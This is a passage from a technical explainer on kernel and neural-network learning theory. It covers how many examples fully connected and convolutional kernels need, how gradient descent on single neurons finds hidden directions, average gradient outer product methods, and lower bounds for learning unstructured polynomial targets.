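- The data vary in too few directions, which matters for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK. The researchers measure this by (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i² and recommend a value of at least about 20. (This is a different effective dimension from d_eff. In the last row of the table above it would be about 62.)
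- The data are too far from Gaussian. Agreement was worse for MNIST digits than for colour photographs, and worst for a table of mushroom characteristics.

The ReLU NTK's power series converges only up to t = 1, where the kernel has a square-root singularity, but about half of all Gaussian samples are longer than average and can give inner products above 1. As a result, c_k grows like a factorial, and the predicted eigenvalues eventually rise with degree. The researchers avoided this by stopping the series at a degree between five and ten. For the NTK they also rescaled the images to equal length, made the variances more equal and used a large bias variance, so the agreement may not hold for an arbitrary ReLU network on raw images.

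### Convolution: eigenvalues that depend on distance

A convolutional network applies its first-layer weights to small patches of the input and combines neighbouring patches layer by layer. Rotating the whole input mixes the patches, so its kernel is not rotation-invariant, and functions of the same degree can have different eigenvalues. Xiao introduces the effect with five polynomials in 10 dimensions, numbering the coordinates from 0 to 9. A fully connected kernel needs a number of examples that depends only on degree:

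| Function | Degree | Order of examples, fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| x_9 | 1 | 10 |
| x_0x_1 | 2 | 100 |
| x_0x_8 | 2 | 100 |
| x_2x_3x_5 | 3 | 1,000 |
| x_6x_7(x_6² − x_7²) | 4 | 10,000 |

The last function has the highest degree but depends on only two neighbouring coordinates, while x_0x_8 has low degree but depends on two distant ones. A suitable convolutional network can learn both about as easily as a fully connected network learns a quadratic function.

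Xiao's theorem states that an eigenfunction's eigenvalue lies between two constant multiples of d^(−L), where L is its learning index. The index is the sum of two parts:

- The frequency index is the degree multiplied by a, where each patch has about d^a coordinates.
- The spatial index measures how far apart the patches are in the network. Draw the smallest tree that connects the patches in the function to the output. Wherever the network averages over d^b branches, each branch in the tree adds b to the index.

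The derivative argument for the fully connected kernel also explains these exponents. The convolutional kernel depends on one cosine t_v for each patch v, and each layer averages over neighbouring patches before applying a nonlinear function. Differentiating with respect to t_v gives a factor of one over the number of branches at each average between patch v and the output. Once patches merge, they share the remaining factors, so derivatives involving nearby patches shrink less than those involving distant ones. Each patch lies on its own sphere, which contributes one factor of its dimension for each degree.

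As an example, 256 coordinates can be split into 64 patches of four and passed through three layers that each average over four branches. A product of two coordinates in the same patch then has an eigenvalue of order (1/4)³ · (1/4)², or 1/1,024. If the two coordinates lie in patches that merge only at the last average, each coordinate has its own three factors of 1/4, and the eigenvalue is of order 1/65,536, or 1/256², the same as for a fully connected kernel.

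A kernel trained on d^s examples, where s is not itself a possible value of the index, learns the functions with L below s and none of those with L above it. For 256 coordinates, the indices are as follows:

| Function | Fully connected | Filters of 16 | Filters of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two coordinates in the same patch of four | 2 | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| Two distant coordinates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
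| Degree five, within one patch of four | 5 | 3 | 2 |

For the degree-five function, smaller filters reduce the number of examples needed from order 10¹² to about 17 million, then to about 65,000. The limit on the kernel's trace still holds. In regular networks of this kind, about d^L functions have index L, so convolution gives larger eigenvalues to a small set of short-range functions. A general long-range function of degree five still needs d^5 examples.

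The architecture can also rule out some functions completely. With one convolutional layer and a linear output, the network is a sum of functions of single patches, so a product of coordinates from two patches has eigenvalue zero. Deeper convolutional networks can represent such products because later nonlinearities act on several patches together.

Xiao tested the predictions on a sum of eight such functions with 327,680 examples, or about 256^2.3. The fully connected kernel learned the linear and quadratic functions but not those of degree three or higher. With filters of size four, the convolutional kernel cut the error on the degree-five function by more than half, and a finite network trained by stochastic gradient descent learned it almost perfectly. The distant product has the same index of 2, but the finite network learned it more slowly than a degree-four function with index 9/4.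 The theory does not explain this reversal, which may come from training outside the lazy regime.

Global average pooling, which averages the final layer over all positions, makes the predictions unaffected by shifts of the input. In the theory, pooling over w positions divides the number of examples needed by w but leaves the eigenvalues, and hence the training time, unchanged. Xiao compared ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with a version without pooling. Trained on an eighth of ImageNet, the network reached 57.7% accuracy with pooling and 38.4% without. On the full dataset, it reached 76.5% and 74.5%, which fits the prediction that pooling matters less when data are plentiful.

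The theorem assumes that filters do not overlap and that the patches are independent and each uniform on its own sphere, but neighbouring patches of a photograph are strongly correlated. The conditions on the activation also exclude the ordinary ReLU, whose random-feature kernel is positive at t = 0 and lacks some degrees.

### A single neuron

Even with uniform inputs and no convolution, a network can avoid needing order d^k examples by moving its hidden weights. The simplest example is a target that is itself one neuron, σ(⟨w, x⟩), for an unknown unit vector w. Unless σ is a polynomial, the target has energy at infinitely many degrees, so a kernel trained on order d^γ examples misses some of that energy for every fixed γ. By contrast, Ghorbani and colleagues report earlier work showing that a network with one hidden neuron learns such a target from about d log d examples.

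The size of the gap depends heavily on σ. For a ReLU neuron in high dimension, degrees zero to two contain 97.7% of the energy, so a kernel that learns only quadratic functions has an error of about 2%. Reducing the error below 1% requires the degree-four part, which has 4.4 million harmonics in 100 dimensions.

A neuron that outputs +1 on one side of a plane and −1 on the other, the limit of an increasingly steep tanh, is much harder for the kernel to learn. Its energy is about 0.64 at degree one, 0.11 at degree three and 0.05 at degree five, so a kernel that learns everything up to degree four still misses about a quarter of the target. In 100 dimensions, there are about 92 million degree-five harmonics.

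Finding w takes far fewer examples. The average of y_i x_i over the training set estimates a_1 w, where a_1 is the first Hermite coefficient of σ. Each coordinate has a random error of order 1/√n, so the total error is of order √(d/n), and n need only be a large multiple of d. For the ±1 neuron with 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the estimated direction is about 7 degrees from w. The best predictor that uses only this direction has an error of about 0.11, and fitting it is a one-dimensional problem. With the same examples, no dot-product kernel can get its error below about 0.36 on average, even with the best possible coefficients.

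This shortcut requires a_1 to be nonzero. It also relies on knowing that the target depends on a single direction.

### How many examples moving weights need

Suppose that stochastic gradient descent trains one neuron σ(⟨v, x⟩), using a new example at each step and keeping v at length one. Let q, often called the information exponent, be the lowest positive degree at which σ has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. The overlap m = ⟨v, w⟩ starts at order 1/√d in magnitude, and we can take it to be positive. The average product of the two neurons' outputs is Σ_k a_k² m^k, so the gradient increases m at a rate of order m^(q−1).

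Each example also adds a random vector of squared length about d to the gradient. With step size η, rescaling v to length one reduces m by about η²dm per step, while the useful part of the gradient increases m by about ηm^(q−1). For q ≥ 3, m can grow from 1/√d only if η is at most of order d^(−q/2), and reaching a large overlap then takes about d^(q−1) steps. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2021) proved bounds of this order for q ≥ 3, and bounds of about d examples for q = 1 and d examples up to logarithmic factors for q = 2.

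For q = 3 in 100 dimensions, the neuron needs on the order of d² = 10,000 examples, while a kernel needs on the order of d³ = 1,000,000 to learn just the target's lowest-degree component. If σ also has higher-degree components, the kernel needs still more examples to learn them, but the neuron does not, because learning w determines all of the target's components.

Other work extends this to networks with many neurons:

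- Ba and colleagues (2022) analysed a single gradient step on the hidden weights, with n, d and the width in fixed proportion. A small step improves the random features but cannot beat the best linear predictor. A step that grows with the square root of the width can beat dot-product kernels on some targets that depend on one direction.
- Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) studied polynomials of degree p that depend on r directions of Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent needs about d²r + dr^p examples, provided that the target's average matrix of second derivatives has rank r. For d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, that is about 22,000, ignoring constants, compared with d⁴ = 10⁸ for a kernel.
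- Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022, 2023) studied targets that depend on a few coordinates. Networks can learn nearly all functions such as x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 from order d examples, because each term adds only one new coordinate to those already found. The product x_1x_2x_3 alone adds three at once. They conjectured that when the largest such leap is L, training takes a computing time of about d^(max(L,2)), and proved a version of this for some Gaussian targets.

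All these results concern targets that depend on only a few directions in the input, and most of the proofs use simplified training, such as fitting one layer at a time.

The kernel's eigenvalues may still help predict the order of learning even when the hidden weights move substantially. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on single Hermite polynomials of Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m images, and recorded the time until the squared error reached 0.1. In the lazy regime, training time was proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the predicted eigenvalue. When the hidden weights moved substantially, it was close to 1/√λ. The order stayed the same, but a function with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller took about 100 times longer to learn, compared with 10,000 times longer in the lazy regime. Changing the width, batch size or learning rate did not alter the exponent.

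### Finding the directions from a kernel fit

A fixed kernel can reveal the relevant directions before it predicts the target well. Suppose that the target is f*(x) = h(Ux), where the r rows of U are unknown orthonormal directions. All gradients of f* lie in the space spanned by those rows. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, fit f̂ by kernel ridge regression and compute the d × d matrix

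(1/n) Σ_i ∇f̂(x_i) ∇f̂(x_i)ᵀ.

The r leading eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product estimate the relevant directions. With n = d^(p+δ) examples, for δ between zero and one, the kernel's fitted function f̂ is close to the part of the target of degree p or less. If the gradients of that part span all r directions, the span of the leading eigenvectors converges to the correct space as d grows. The number of examples needed to find the directions therefore depends on the lowest degree p at which this happens, while the number the same kernel needs to predict accurately depends on the highest degree in the target.

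For example, let z_1 and z_2 be the coordinates of x along two unknown directions. Zhu and colleagues tested these targets:

| Target | Examples to find the directions | Examples for the kernel to predict accurately |
|---|---|---|
| z_1 + h_4(z_1) | d^(1+δ) | above d⁴ |
| z_1z_2 + ½(z_1² − 1)(z_2² − 1) | d^(2+δ) | above d⁴ |

In both targets, half the energy is at degree four, so a kernel can find the directions while its prediction error is still about half the target's energy. For the first target, a linear fit is enough to find the directions, and its gradient is essentially the average of y_i x_i from the single-neuron example.

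The theorem covers inputs on the Boolean cube, polynomial targets and a fixed number of directions. No single coordinate may account for too much of the relevant space, which excludes a target that depends on x_1 alone. In simulations with d = 100, the estimated directions became accurate while the test error remained large, as predicted. The researchers also tried Gaussian inputs and directions that each involved only about four coordinates. They conclude that the method works more widely than the theorem guarantees.

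To improve prediction, they used the matrix to stretch the inputs along the estimated directions and then fit the kernel again, a procedure called a recursive feature machine. They proved that one update amplifies the relevant directions relative to the others. The inputs then resemble those in the model of Ghorbani and colleagues, with large variance in the signal directions and a smaller effective dimension. How much this lowers the error of the second fit is still a conjecture, but in the simulations, repeated updates substantially improved the predictions and the estimated directions.

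### Targets without structure

None of these methods can avoid the d^k cost for a general degree-k target. Suppose that the target's N(d,k) coefficients are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. Each noise-free label gives one linear equation in those coefficients, so n labels determine at most n combinations of them. The other N(d,k) − n combinations remain as uncertain as before. Even the best possible predictor then has an average error of at least

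(1 − n/N(d,k)) F_k,

where F_k is the target's expected energy. The argument places no restriction on the method, so it covers networks of any architecture, trained in any way and for any length of time. In 100 dimensions, 1,000 examples leave at least 80% of a random quadratic function's energy unexplained on average.

A target can depend on many directions and still be structured. The cubic target Σ_i (x_i³ − 3x_i) depends on all d coordinates, but it is a sum of d functions of one variable, so it takes far fewer numbers to describe than a general cubic. Ghorbani and colleagues noted in 2019 that a network with a number of neurons proportional to d can approximate it well.

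The same bound applies to a dot-product kernel on uniform inputs even when the target is simple, so with 1,000 examples the kernel misses at least 80% of x_1x_2 on average. Another method could find x_1x_2 from the same examples by correlating the labels with each of the 4,950 products of two coordinates.
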